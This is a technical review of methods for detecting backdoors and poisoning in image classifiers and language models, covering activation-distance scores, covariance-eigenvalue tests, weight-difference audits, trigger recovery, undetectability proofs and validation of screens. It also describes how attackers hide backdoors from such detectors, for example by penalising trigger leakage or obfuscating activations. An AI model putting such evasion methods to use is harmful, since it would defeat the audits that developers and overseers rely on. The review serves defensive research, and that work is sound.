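A high Mahalanobis score means that the activations are unusual compared with the trusted data, but it does not identify the reason. Min and colleagues ran their detector on models without backdoors, and it flagged 92% to 100% of prompts from a well-known family of jailbreaks, which ask the model to play an AI without rules. It also flagged every prompt that contained an unrelated instruction hidden in an email or a programming question.

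Other work uses the same score to detect harmful content. *Trust The Typical* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance separates toxic prompts well from safe ones. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures distances to both benign and malicious activations to detect jailbreaks while a model writes its answer. Using both distances gives a more specific result than using the distance from clean data alone, but it requires examples of the attack.

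Harmless inputs can be unusual too. Min and colleagues found that calibrating on general instructions did not work for emails or programming questions, so a defender would need new trusted examples whenever the model's use changed. A low score doesn't prove that an input is safe, as the contextual trigger showed.

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand contains the trigger and the detector flags 15% of clean inputs, it will raise about 150 false alarms for every triggered input it catches. Refusing every flagged input would make the model much less useful.

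Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based score as a first filter and checking the flagged inputs with functional attribution. If the filter flagged 15% of inputs to Gemma, attribution would add an average of about 1.8 seconds per input instead of 12. But attribution cannot catch triggered inputs that the filter misses. For contextual triggers, the defender would have to set the filter's threshold so low that most inputs would need the slow check.

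## Can a whole model be screened when nobody has the trigger?

A defender can sometimes screen a whole model without the trigger. The eigenvalues of the covariance of its activations on clean inputs are a poor basis for the test, because a backdoor may leave those activations unchanged. More successful methods use extra information, such as a trusted earlier version of the model, the change in its weights, or prompts that are close to the trigger.

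### Why clean inputs may show nothing

Suppose that a clean network would compute the activation vector h(x) for an input x, and that a backdoor shifts this vector by a length a along a direction u when the trigger is present:

$$h'(x)=h(x)+a\,t(x)\,u.$$

Here t(x) is 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. On clean inputs t(x) is always 0, so the backdoored network has the same activations as the clean one, and therefore the same covariance matrix and eigenvalues. A test calibrated to flag 5% of clean networks would also flag 5% of these backdoored ones, however large a is. Any other statistic of the same activations would also fail to distinguish them.

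If a share p of the inputs contains the trigger, and the trigger is equally likely on any input, the variance along u rises by

$$p(1-p)\,a^2.$$

This is the variance that poisoned examples add, with p in place of ε. But a defender who tests a finished model has no reason to expect p to be much above zero. With 100,000 inputs, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and the simple null model used earlier for the spike threshold, a trigger that occurs in one input in 10,000 must cause a shift of about 45σ to push an eigenvalue out of the bulk. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, the defender would need about a billion inputs to detect the same shift. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 inputs would probably not contain the trigger.

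Training rarely isolates a backdoor this completely. It changes weights that clean inputs also use, so planting a backdoor can disturb the activations on clean inputs. Clean networks differ so much from one another that the defender usually needs a reference model to recognise the disturbance.

### Comparing an update with clean updates

MIST (Pasini et al., May 2026) is meant for a defender who has fine-tuned a trusted network on new data that may contain poison. The defender still has the trusted network, its clean training set and some clean test images.

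1. Split the clean training set in half, train a network on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Do this 15 times with different splits.
2. Run the clean test images through each network before and after fine-tuning. For each predicted class, make a histogram of the last convolutional layer's pre-activations, the values before the non-linear function.
3. Measure the distance between the two histograms for each class. With ten classes, every clean update gives a list of ten distances.
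4. Compute the mean and covariance of the 15 lists, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
5. Compute the same distances for the suspect update. Flag it if its squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean updates exceeds a threshold that clean updates should pass only 0.1% of the time.

The histograms in step 2 are the "spectra" of the paper's title. Each one pools the values of all the neurons, so unlike a covariance matrix, it doesn't show which neurons vary together. Suppose one neuron has the values 1 and 3 on two images. Its covariance with a second neuron is 1 if the second neuron also has 1 and 3, and −1 if the second has 3 and 1. The pooled histogram is the same in both cases. MIST computes a covariance matrix in step 4, but that matrix describes how the distances for different classes vary across clean updates.

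Pasini and colleagues tested eight attacks on four image datasets, with ten backdoored updates for each attack on each dataset and ten clean updates for each dataset. They then repeated the test with one more clean update before the suspect one. The column headings of their second table appear to be in the wrong order, so the counts below use the order that fits most of the stated accuracies.

| Dataset | Backdoored updates flagged | Clean updates flagged | Backdoored, after an extra clean update | Clean, after an extra clean update |
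|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| House numbers | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

Accuracy, averaged with equal weight on clean and backdoored updates, was 0.95 in the first test and 0.89 in the second. Detection improved slightly in the second test, but accuracy fell because false alarms rose from none to 6 of 40, or 15%, although the threshold should allow only 0.1%. This happened after a single extra update, though Pasini and colleagues call the test multi-step. They attribute the false alarms to the network's drift away from the original reference and suggest recomputing the reference when new clean data become available.

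The threshold would be unreliable even without drift. The traffic sign data has 43 classes, and 15 lists are too few to estimate the covariance of 43 distances well, so shrinkage determines much of the result. The clean updates also came from the same datasets as the reference. A harmless batch of images from a new source might change the histograms as much as poison does.

Even so, these backdoors clearly left traces in the activations of clean images. Three older methods, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the finished network, had average accuracies of 0.64 to 0.75 on the same models. But their task was harder because they don't use a trusted predecessor.

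### Comparing a language model with its base

Developers often fine-tune language models from a public base model, which can serve as the reference. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of using the base model this way, testing them on the same backdoors. In one experiment, they trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B to mention whales in its answers whenever a prompt contained a certain string. The trained model did so on 94% of prompts with the string and none without it.

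They compared the fine-tuned model with its base in three ways:

- **Outputs.** Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary text and counts how often each token is among the 100 whose scores fine-tuning raised most.
- **Activations.** The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of ordinary texts. It then translates this direction into a ranked list of tokens.
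- **Weights.** The third method subtracts the base model's weights, finds the leading singular vectors of the difference and translates those into tokens.

The weight comparison can detect a change that clean activations don't show. A singular value decomposition writes the change in a weight matrix as

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

If m is the vector that the matrix multiplies, the fine-tuned model adds $\sigma_i (v_i\cdot m)u_i$ to the layer's output for each i. When $v_1\cdot m$ is zero for every clean input, the $i=1$ term has no effect on clean activations, even if $\sigma_1$ is very large. The defender can still find $\sigma_1$ and $u_1$ by subtracting the weights.

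Petrowitsch and colleagues then changed the backdoor in three ways to make it harder to find. They penalised the model during training for giving whale words a probability above one in a million on clean prompts. They reordered and rescaled the model's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise. They also trained a version in which only the matrices that read a layer's input could change, while the weight comparison uses the matrices that write its output. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word among 72,558 tokens.

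| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Penalised on clean prompts | Hidden units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Weights | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, improved translation | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

The improved translation estimates how the later layers would change a direction before it reaches the output, while the simpler version treats the direction as unchanged.

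The penalty made the backdoor very difficult to find in outputs and activations on clean text, but not in the weights. This is the best evidence here that an attacker can bring a backdoor close to the silent case. It doesn't test the argument directly, because the penalty applied to the words that the score is designed to find, and the study did not compute covariance eigenvalues. The reordering doesn't change the vectors passed between layers, so it wouldn't affect an eigenvalue test on them, but that test would still work only if the backdoor left a trace in clean activations.

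A high rank doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight comparison ranked refusal words as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The comparison detected that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off. Computing the ranks also requires knowing the target word. A defender who doesn't know it would have to read the lists and decide which words look suspicious. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than an attacker may be able to insert into a large fine-tuning dataset.

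### Using the weight change to find a direction

The weight comparison builds on *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which uses the singular vectors to monitor inputs. The method takes the 20 leading output directions from each of two weight changes per layer, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation vector and each direction, and flags an input if any similarity falls outside the range seen so far on ordinary traffic.

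The monitor flagged every triggered conversation on four of the five backdoored models that other researchers had fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that limits each weight change to a few directions. On the fifth it flagged 67%, probably because its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary traffic. On models with unrestricted fine-tuning, it flagged an average of between 56% and 99%, depending on the trigger. At most 1.04% of ordinary inputs caused a false alarm.

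In an experiment on one model, Zhong and Raghunathan compared a covariance test with a direction taken from the model's weights. The leading eigenvectors of activations for a mixture of clean and triggered prompts separated the two groups when the mixture contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. The direction from the weights separated them cleanly. Because the defender knows this direction in advance, a single triggered input can be enough to reveal the backdoor.

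To audit a whole model, the method collects the conversations that produced the most extreme similarities and looks for a pattern in them. Zhong and Raghunathan say the method cannot find a backdoor if none of those conversations contains the trigger. It also requires the base model's weights. In a trial that used only the fine-tuned model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

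Gupta (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, argues on theoretical grounds for testing weight changes instead of activation covariance. Gupta's reason is that a weight change may look more like independent noise than activations do, in which case the usual spike threshold would apply to it. The paper is an unreviewed personal note with no experiments, and it concerns models with misaligned goals instead of triggers, so it only suggests an approach to try.

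Suppose that fine-tuning adds a signal of total strength τ, measured in units of the noise variance, and spreads it evenly over r directions. Each direction then has strength τ/r, which exceeds the threshold √γ only if

$$r<\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\gamma}}.$$

Here γ is the ratio of the matrix's smaller dimension to its larger one. In a square matrix γ is 1, so a signal with a total strength of 4 would stand out only if it occupied fewer than four directions. An attacker could hide it by spreading it over four or more.

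The argument supports a backdoor test only if harmless fine-tuning spreads its changes widely, which Gupta presents as an untested assumption. LoRA is a counterexample because it concentrates harmless changes too. The results of Petrowitsch and colleagues support the narrower claim that weights can reveal a backdoor that does not show in activations on clean inputs. Their control models show why a strong direction in the weights is not enough to identify a backdoor.

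### Measuring sensitivity to small changes in the input

A defender without a base model can instead examine how small changes to clean inputs affect the network's loss. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) does this using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It compares the Hessian with respect to the network's weights and the Hessian with respect to its input.

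In linear regression, the Hessian with respect to the weights is proportional to the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Its outlying eigenvalues therefore come from differences between class averages, as with natural subgroups. If an attacker adds a small pattern δ to a small share of the images, the class averages move by at most about that share times the length of δ. This is tiny compared with the distances between classes, so Granziol and Flynn don't expect poisoning to create a new outlying eigenvalue.

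The argument concerns raw inputs, so it agrees with the earlier finding that the spectral signature test fails on raw images and doesn't contradict the test's success in late layers, where training has amplified the trigger. It also claims only that the spike is small, not that detection is impossible. With enough training data and simple noise, even a small spike can separate from the bulk of the eigenvalues.

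The Hessian with respect to the input, H, behaves differently. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

On inputs that the network classifies well, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is close to zero. If adding the trigger δ raises the loss by ΔL, the curvature in the direction of δ must be about $2\Delta L/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. For a trigger that changes four pixels by 1 each and raises the loss by 6, the curvature is about 3. A smaller trigger with the same effect requires more curvature, so it should be easier to detect. The defender doesn't need the trigger, because the derivatives describe the effect of small changes in every direction.

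Granziol and Flynn also use random matrix theory to predict how poisoning affects a regression model. They assume that the clean inputs are pure noise, unrelated to the labels. As the poisoned fraction grows, the learned weights and the top eigenvector of the input Hessian both align more closely with the trigger. The trigger is unusually easy to find in this setting because it is the only real pattern in the data.

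The prediction also held for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. A small cross was added to a corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0, and these images were labelled "0". The top eigenvector of the input Hessian clearly showed the cross, and the second looked like the top eigenvector of a clean model.

The method was less reliable on deeper networks. As the poisoned fraction fell on CIFAR-10, the outlying eigenvalue disappeared well before the backdoor stopped working, and results on the much larger ImageNet dataset were similar. One possible reason is that neurons that respond to the trigger are completely inactive near clean images. Small changes to the input would then not affect them, so they would not contribute to the derivatives.

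In a small test on the language model GPT-2, the pieces of a secret password rose in the top eigenvector from ranks between 30,000 and 49,000 to ranks between 57 and 97. Ordinary tokens still had much larger values, so a defender would have to check dozens of them before finding the password. Unlike a covariance test, the method also requires second derivatives of the loss. Granziol and Flynn studied only fixed patterns and say that their theory doesn't extend to deep networks.

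### Testing prompts close to the trigger

A backdoor direction that is inactive on most inputs may still activate on inputs that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses this by fine-tuning a clean public model, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but it has little opportunity to learn the backdoor because the trigger is not in those prompts.

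They then run both models on new prompts. One of their two scores adds up the difference in direction between the activation vectors at every layer:

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\frac{h^{\text{anchor}}_\ell(x)\cdot h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)}{\lVert h^{\text{anchor}}_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\rVert}\right).$$

A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that the anchor did not learn to imitate.

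For the main test, they used a language model to write 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and to rate how closely each group was related to each backdoor. They ranked the groups by score and measured the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as those groups move down the list. The last two columns of the table show the average score on triggers and on near-misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor. Both averages are in units of the standard deviation on ordinary prompts.

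| Trigger | nDCG, random order | nDCG, measured | Score on triggers | Score on near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
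| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205 | 33.2 |
| Memorised suffix, first model | 0.31 | 0.85 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Memorised suffix, second model | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

For all eight backdoored models, the nDCG was well above the value for a random order. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that merely mentioned the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, although they did not activate the backdoor. Prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. This second result is weaker evidence, because one or two of the 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores followed a bell curve.

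The method depends on having prompts near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, which they thought any large collection would contain. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter but not when it is an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects to test.

The method did not find the two memorised suffixes, despite the high nDCG values for them. It ranked harmful requests highly, and these models had learned to comply with harmful requests when the suffix was present. Part of that signal may come from ordinary differences between models rather than tampering. The anchor was related to the suspects but was not their direct ancestor, and two separately trained chat models usually differ in how they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering.

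The result is a ranking for a person to investigate, not a decision about whether the model has a backdoor. Each audit requires a clean anchor and a new fine-tuning run, neither of which a covariance test needs. The experiments covered only models with seven to nine billion parameters.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026 that tries to recover the trigger itself. It requires neither a reference model nor prior knowledge of the backdoor, and is based on three observations about backdoored language models:

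- They often memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. When a prompt contains only the special tokens that mark the start of a conversation, the model may write out parts of those examples, including the trigger.
- Parts of a trigger often work. A backdoor that responds to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars may also respond to the first half of it.
- The trigger changes the model's attention, so that the model processes the trigger tokens almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much more predictable if the backdoor produces a fixed reply.

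The scanner first collects text the model has memorised and picks out suspicious strings. It then scores each string by how well it fits these observations and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company describes it as effective, with few false alarms, but its announcement gives no detection rates. The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

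The scanner also needs the model to have memorised the poisoned examples, which does not always happen. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in the backdoored model they checked. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the extraction step alone. They sampled 2,000 texts from each of their models and ranked tokens by how much more often each appeared there than in the base model's texts. No part of a trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. They did not run the complete scanner, which might have done better.

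A list of candidate triggers would solve the covariance test's main problem. The defender could add a candidate string to half of a set of clean prompts, making p = ½ and the added variance a²/4. With 2,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a shift of about 2.4σ would then pass the spike threshold under the simple null model, compared with 45σ in the earlier example. Any unusual string will shift the activations somewhat, so the defender would need to compare the result with those for other strings of the same kind. Running each prompt with and without the string and comparing the answers would be simpler still, unless the backdoor's effect on the answers is too subtle to notice.

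## Are there backdoors that no covariance test can find?

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of deep networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no test of the finished network, including a covariance test, can reliably detect. The proof does not cover networks in common use, but covariance tests can still miss backdoors in them. A spike may be too weak for the available data or take too long to find, and poisoned examples may differ little from clean ones in the layer under test.

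### Spikes below the threshold

If a spike's strength θ is below √γ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2013) works out how much evidence of the spike the eigenvalues still contain in that case. The paper assumes Gaussian data with equal noise in every direction, plus one spike in an unknown direction, and lets n and d grow together.

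Under these assumptions, the largest eigenvalue follows the same Tracy–Widom law with and without the spike. A test that uses only this eigenvalue and flags 5% of clean datasets will therefore also flag 5% of datasets with a spike. Adding the second or the tenth eigenvalue to the test doesn't improve detection.

The eigenvalues as a whole do contain some information, because a weak spike moves them very slightly from where the Marchenko–Pastur law puts them. If the defender knows that σ² = 1, the best test for a spike of strength θ amounts to computing

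$$T=-\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ln(z-\lambda_j),\qquad z=(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right),$$

and reporting a spike if T is unusually large. Above the threshold, z is the position of the largest eigenvalue. Below it, no eigenvalue lies there, but T can still detect a slight movement of the others towards z.

Onatski and colleagues also calculated the highest detection rate that any eigenvalue test can achieve. If the defender has to estimate σ² and accepts a false-alarm rate of α, that rate is

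$$1-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\sqrt{-\tfrac12\big[\ln(1-r^2)+r^2\big]}\right),\qquad r=\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\gamma}},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The table applies this formula to the earlier example of 125 poisoned images among 5,125 in 4,096 dimensions, where the threshold corresponds to a shift of 6.1σ. The false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Length of Δ | θ as a share of the threshold | Highest possible detection rate |
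|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 24% | 5.3% |
| 4σ | 43% | 6.1% |
| 5σ | 67% | 8.4% |
| 5.5σ | 81% | 12% |
| 6σ | 96% | 23% |

For a defender who relies on eigenvalues, the threshold is close to a hard limit. Other researchers had called it "the fundamental asymptotic limit of sample-eigenvalue-based detection". Onatski and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because the highest possible detection rate rises to 100% as the spike approaches the threshold. But the rate rises so slowly that catching 80% of spikes with 5% false alarms would require θ to be within about a millionth of the threshold, and no real dataset follows the theory that closely.

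An attacker who uses several triggers may cause several weak spikes. *Signal Detection in High Dimension* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2012) shows that the older tests then fall far short of the best possible detection rate, at least when there are only a few spikes. A likelihood ratio test on all the eigenvalues comes close to that rate.

These limits apply only to tests based on eigenvalues. A covariance matrix records only variances and correlations. For example, numbers that are −1 half the time and 1 half the time have the same variance as a standard normal distribution, but their histograms are clearly different. Poisoned and clean activations together form a mixture rather than a single Gaussian, so a test of the distribution's shape might find a backdoor that the eigenvalues don't reveal. A defender who knows something about the direction of the shift can also do better than an eigenvalue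 test.

### Spikes confined to a few neurons

The defender might know, for instance, that a trigger affects only a few neurons, as in the traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues. Statisticians call the direction of such a shift sparse. Suppose the shift in the example involves only 20 of the 4,096 neurons. If the defender knew which 20, a covariance matrix of those neurons alone would have a γ of 0.004, and a shift of 1.6σ would be enough to exceed the threshold.

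Without that knowledge, the defender could in principle test every group of 20 neurons. Noise alone would produce some large eigenvalues among so many groups, so the cutoff would have to be higher. A standard bound for Gaussian noise gives a cutoff of about 1.65σ², which a shift of 5.2σ would reach. This improves on 6.1σ, but there are about 7 × 10⁵³ groups to test.

Faster methods exist, such as checking the variance of one neuron at a time, but they work best when very few neurons are involved. Berthet and Rigollet proved in 2013 that, if another problem called planted clique is hard, some sparse spikes are strong enough for exhaustive search to detect but too weak for any fast algorithm. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. The theorem describes what happens as datasets grow, so it doesn't give the size of the gap between exhaustive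 search and fast algorithms for 4,096 neurons.

The planted clique problem starts with a network of n points in which each pair is linked with probability one half. Someone may then secretly choose k of the points and link every pair among them, forming a clique. The task is to determine whether a clique was planted, or to find it.

In a network of n = 1,000,000 points, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 40 points, so an exhaustive search could detect a planted clique that is only slightly larger. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, explain that every known fast algorithm needs a clique whose size is at least proportional to √n, which is 1,000 here. Their algorithms find smaller cliques than earlier algorithms of similar speed, but the minimum size still grows in proportion to √n.

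### Whether planted clique is still believed to be hard

In October 2026, AI systems refuted several assumptions about which problems are hard, but the planted clique assumption does not appear to be one of them.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted assumptions about how hard it is to find three numbers that add up to zero and to find shortest routes. Its results also refute the "zero-weight k-clique" hypotheses. Despite their name, those hypotheses concern a different problem, in which the links have weights that must add up to zero.

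OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The hypothesis implied that finding cliques is very slow on the worst possible networks. That may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports it. The planted clique problem concerns random networks, and nobody thought it required exponential time, since checking every group of slightly more than 2 log₂ n points takes much less. As Hirahara and Shimizu state it in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (2024), the conjecture is only that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a planted clique much smaller than √n. They proved that most versions of the conjecture are equivalent.

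Researchers were still using related assumptions that month. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) uses its own conjecture to derive a gap between exhaustive and fast tests for a version of planted clique with Gaussian noise. In December, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find a large clique in a given network than trying every group. His statement is only indirect evidence about planted clique because it concerns the general problem.

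The October results are still a reason for caution. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he had believed the assumptions that have now been refuted. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, though he admitted this was not mathematical evidence. Planted clique has somewhat better support, because researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms cannot solve it. Refuting it would also take a bigger advance than the one for the three-number problem, where the exponent of the running time fell only from 2 to 1.9992. If someone found a fast algorithm for planted clique, the theorem about sparse spikes would rest on a false assumption, but detecting those spikes might still be hard.

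### Networks with provably undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of hardness to backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They proved that for some simple networks with random features, no fast test can distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights. One of their two constructions relies on the hardness of detecting sparse spikes. A defender computes activations from the weights and some inputs, so the result also rules out fast covariance tests on any inputs the defender can obtain without knowing the backdoor.

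Bogdanov and colleagues point out that both constructions are limited to networks with one hidden layer. The backdoor in the construction without sparse spikes is also of little use to the attacker, because an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples without it. They cite a 2026 result that uses sparse spikes to get a similar guarantee for pretrained image classifiers. All these guarantees hold only against fast tests, so they depend on hardness assumptions.

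Their own theorem of July 2026 also holds against tests with unlimited computing time. It compares an honest training procedure with a backdoored one using total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all possible tests, between the probabilities of flagging a network from one procedure and a network from the other. If the first layer reduces n input numbers to m, the distance is at most of order

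$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. For a first layer that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, this is 0.1. If the bound were exactly 0.1, a test that flagged 5% of honest networks could flag at most 15% of backdoored ones. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the first layer compresses its input heavily, and a defender with many networks from the same trainer might learn more than from a single one.

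The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, so nearby outputs can come only from nearby first-layer activations.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The third condition is easy to meet, but the first two exclude most networks in use. The image classifiers and language models in the earlier sections learned their first layers from data. Many image networks also use the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero and so can erase differences completely. Bogdanov and colleagues tested their construction only in a small demonstration on pictures of clothing.

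Their backdoor also differs from the usual kind in that it lets the trainer turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost identical. Under the second condition, the first-layer activations of the two inputs must be almost identical too. A Mahalanobis score on those activations would therefore hardly change, even if the defender applied it to the altered input.

Unlimited computing time doesn't help detect the backdoor, because honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs. An exhaustive search would find a pair, but that would not prove that anyone tampered with the network. The theorem uses a cryptographic assumption only to show that nobody without the backdoor can find comparable pairs quickly. Even if that assumption failed, the backdoored and honest networks would be just as hard to tell apart.

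### Poisoned examples that don't stand apart

Ordinary networks have no such guarantee of undetectability, but a covariance test can still miss their backdoors. To classify a truck image with the trigger as a deer, a network only needs to give it activations that the later layers treat as a deer's, and these may be very similar to the activations of real deer images. If the triggered trucks and real deer have the same distribution of activations in some layer, Δ is zero there and no test of that layer can separate them. The spectral signature is therefore an empirical tendency of trained networks, with exceptions.

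In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) studied an early backdoor attack whose poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. It reduced average accuracy on triggered images from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. They then ran the spectral signature test on ten pairs of image classes, specifying which class was poisoned. Each target class had 100 poisoned and 800 clean images, and the test removed 135 images from each.

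| Class pairs | Poisoned images removed, of 100 | Clean images removed, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten pairs | 0 | 135 |
| One pair | 8 | 127 |
| One pair | 55 | 80 |

Removing 135 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned ones on average, so the test did worse than chance for nine of the ten pairs. In the eight pairs where it found none, every poisoned image must have been closer to the average along the top eigenvector than the 135 clean images that the test removed. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images.

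Their training setup probably contributed. They took a network already trained on clean images and retrained only its last layer, so the earlier layers could not develop a stronger signal for the trigger. When they retrained three layers in a variant of the attack, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% to 64.6%, so the attack became weaker. They did not repeat the spectral test on those networks, so it is unclear whether the poisoned images would have become easier to find.

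Other detectors have similar gaps. SPECTRE can fail on some pairs of classes, and SCAn can fail on triggers that change from image to image. For language models, Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that an attacker who controls training can make triggered activations look ordinary to several kinds of detector. Keenan and colleagues' activation-based scores were also less accurate on a model of this type, but functional attribution still worked well.

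## How should a screen be validated on models known to be backdoored?

A tester should run the screen on models with confirmed backdoors and on clean models trained the same way, with every threshold fixed in advance. Some of the attacks, architectures and datasets should be new to the screen's designers. Most published tests are too small to show that a screen would be useful where backdoors are rare, and the backdoored models in public collections may be easier to detect than a real attacker's.

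### Preparing the models

The tester first has to confirm that each backdoor works by measuring how often the behaviour appears with and without the trigger and how well the model performs on ordinary inputs. For one TrojAI round on large language models, Reese and colleagues accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time and the model scored above 38% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

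Such a rule makes the labels reliable but leaves out weaker backdoors, which could still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times. Four detectors perfectly separated the clean and backdoored models in this round, but when Reese and colleagues tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05 for the median detector. A validation set should therefore include weak backdoors, and results on them should be reported separately.

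The clean models should differ from the backdoored ones only in lacking a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models and trained a clean control for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples. Because the controls' training data lacked both the poisoned prompts and the attacker's answers, a detector might separate the groups by responding to any unusual training text. Petrowitsch and colleagues ruled out part of this explanation by training their controls on the trigger with normal answers. It is best to use both kinds of control, along with harmless models fine-tuned for other purposes, such as a new language or medical questions, because most models a defender screens will be of this last kind.

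The tester should fix the threshold, the layer, the number of eigenvectors and the choice of clean inputs before seeing any results. TrojAI divided most of its datasets into three parts. It published the training models, kept the test models on a government server, and kept a separate "holdout" set in case teams tuned their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions. In the submissions that Reese and colleagues examined, detectors often did better on the training models than on the test models, but not noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout set, so the teams had overfitted to the published models but apparently not to the test models.

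A random split of this kind shows how a screen handles new models from the same source. To find out how it handles a new attack, architecture or dataset, the tester has to keep every model with that attack, architecture or dataset out of development. Some TrojAI detectors that did well in one image-classification round did poorly on models from two others.

### What counts as one test

For a screen of training data, it is tempting to count poisoned examples. But all the poisoned examples in one training run share a trigger and a network, so the screen tends to catch nearly all of them or very few, as SPECTRE did on different pairs of classes. Suppose that a tester has ten runs with 500 poisoned images each, and that the outcomes for two images from the same run have a correlation r of 0.5. With m images per run and n in total, the effective number of independent images is

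$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}=\frac{5{,}000}{1+499\times 0.5}\approx 20.$$

The tester should count runs and record whether the backdoor survives retraining in each one. The tester also needs to run the screen on clean datasets to measure how much good data it discards and how that affects accuracy.

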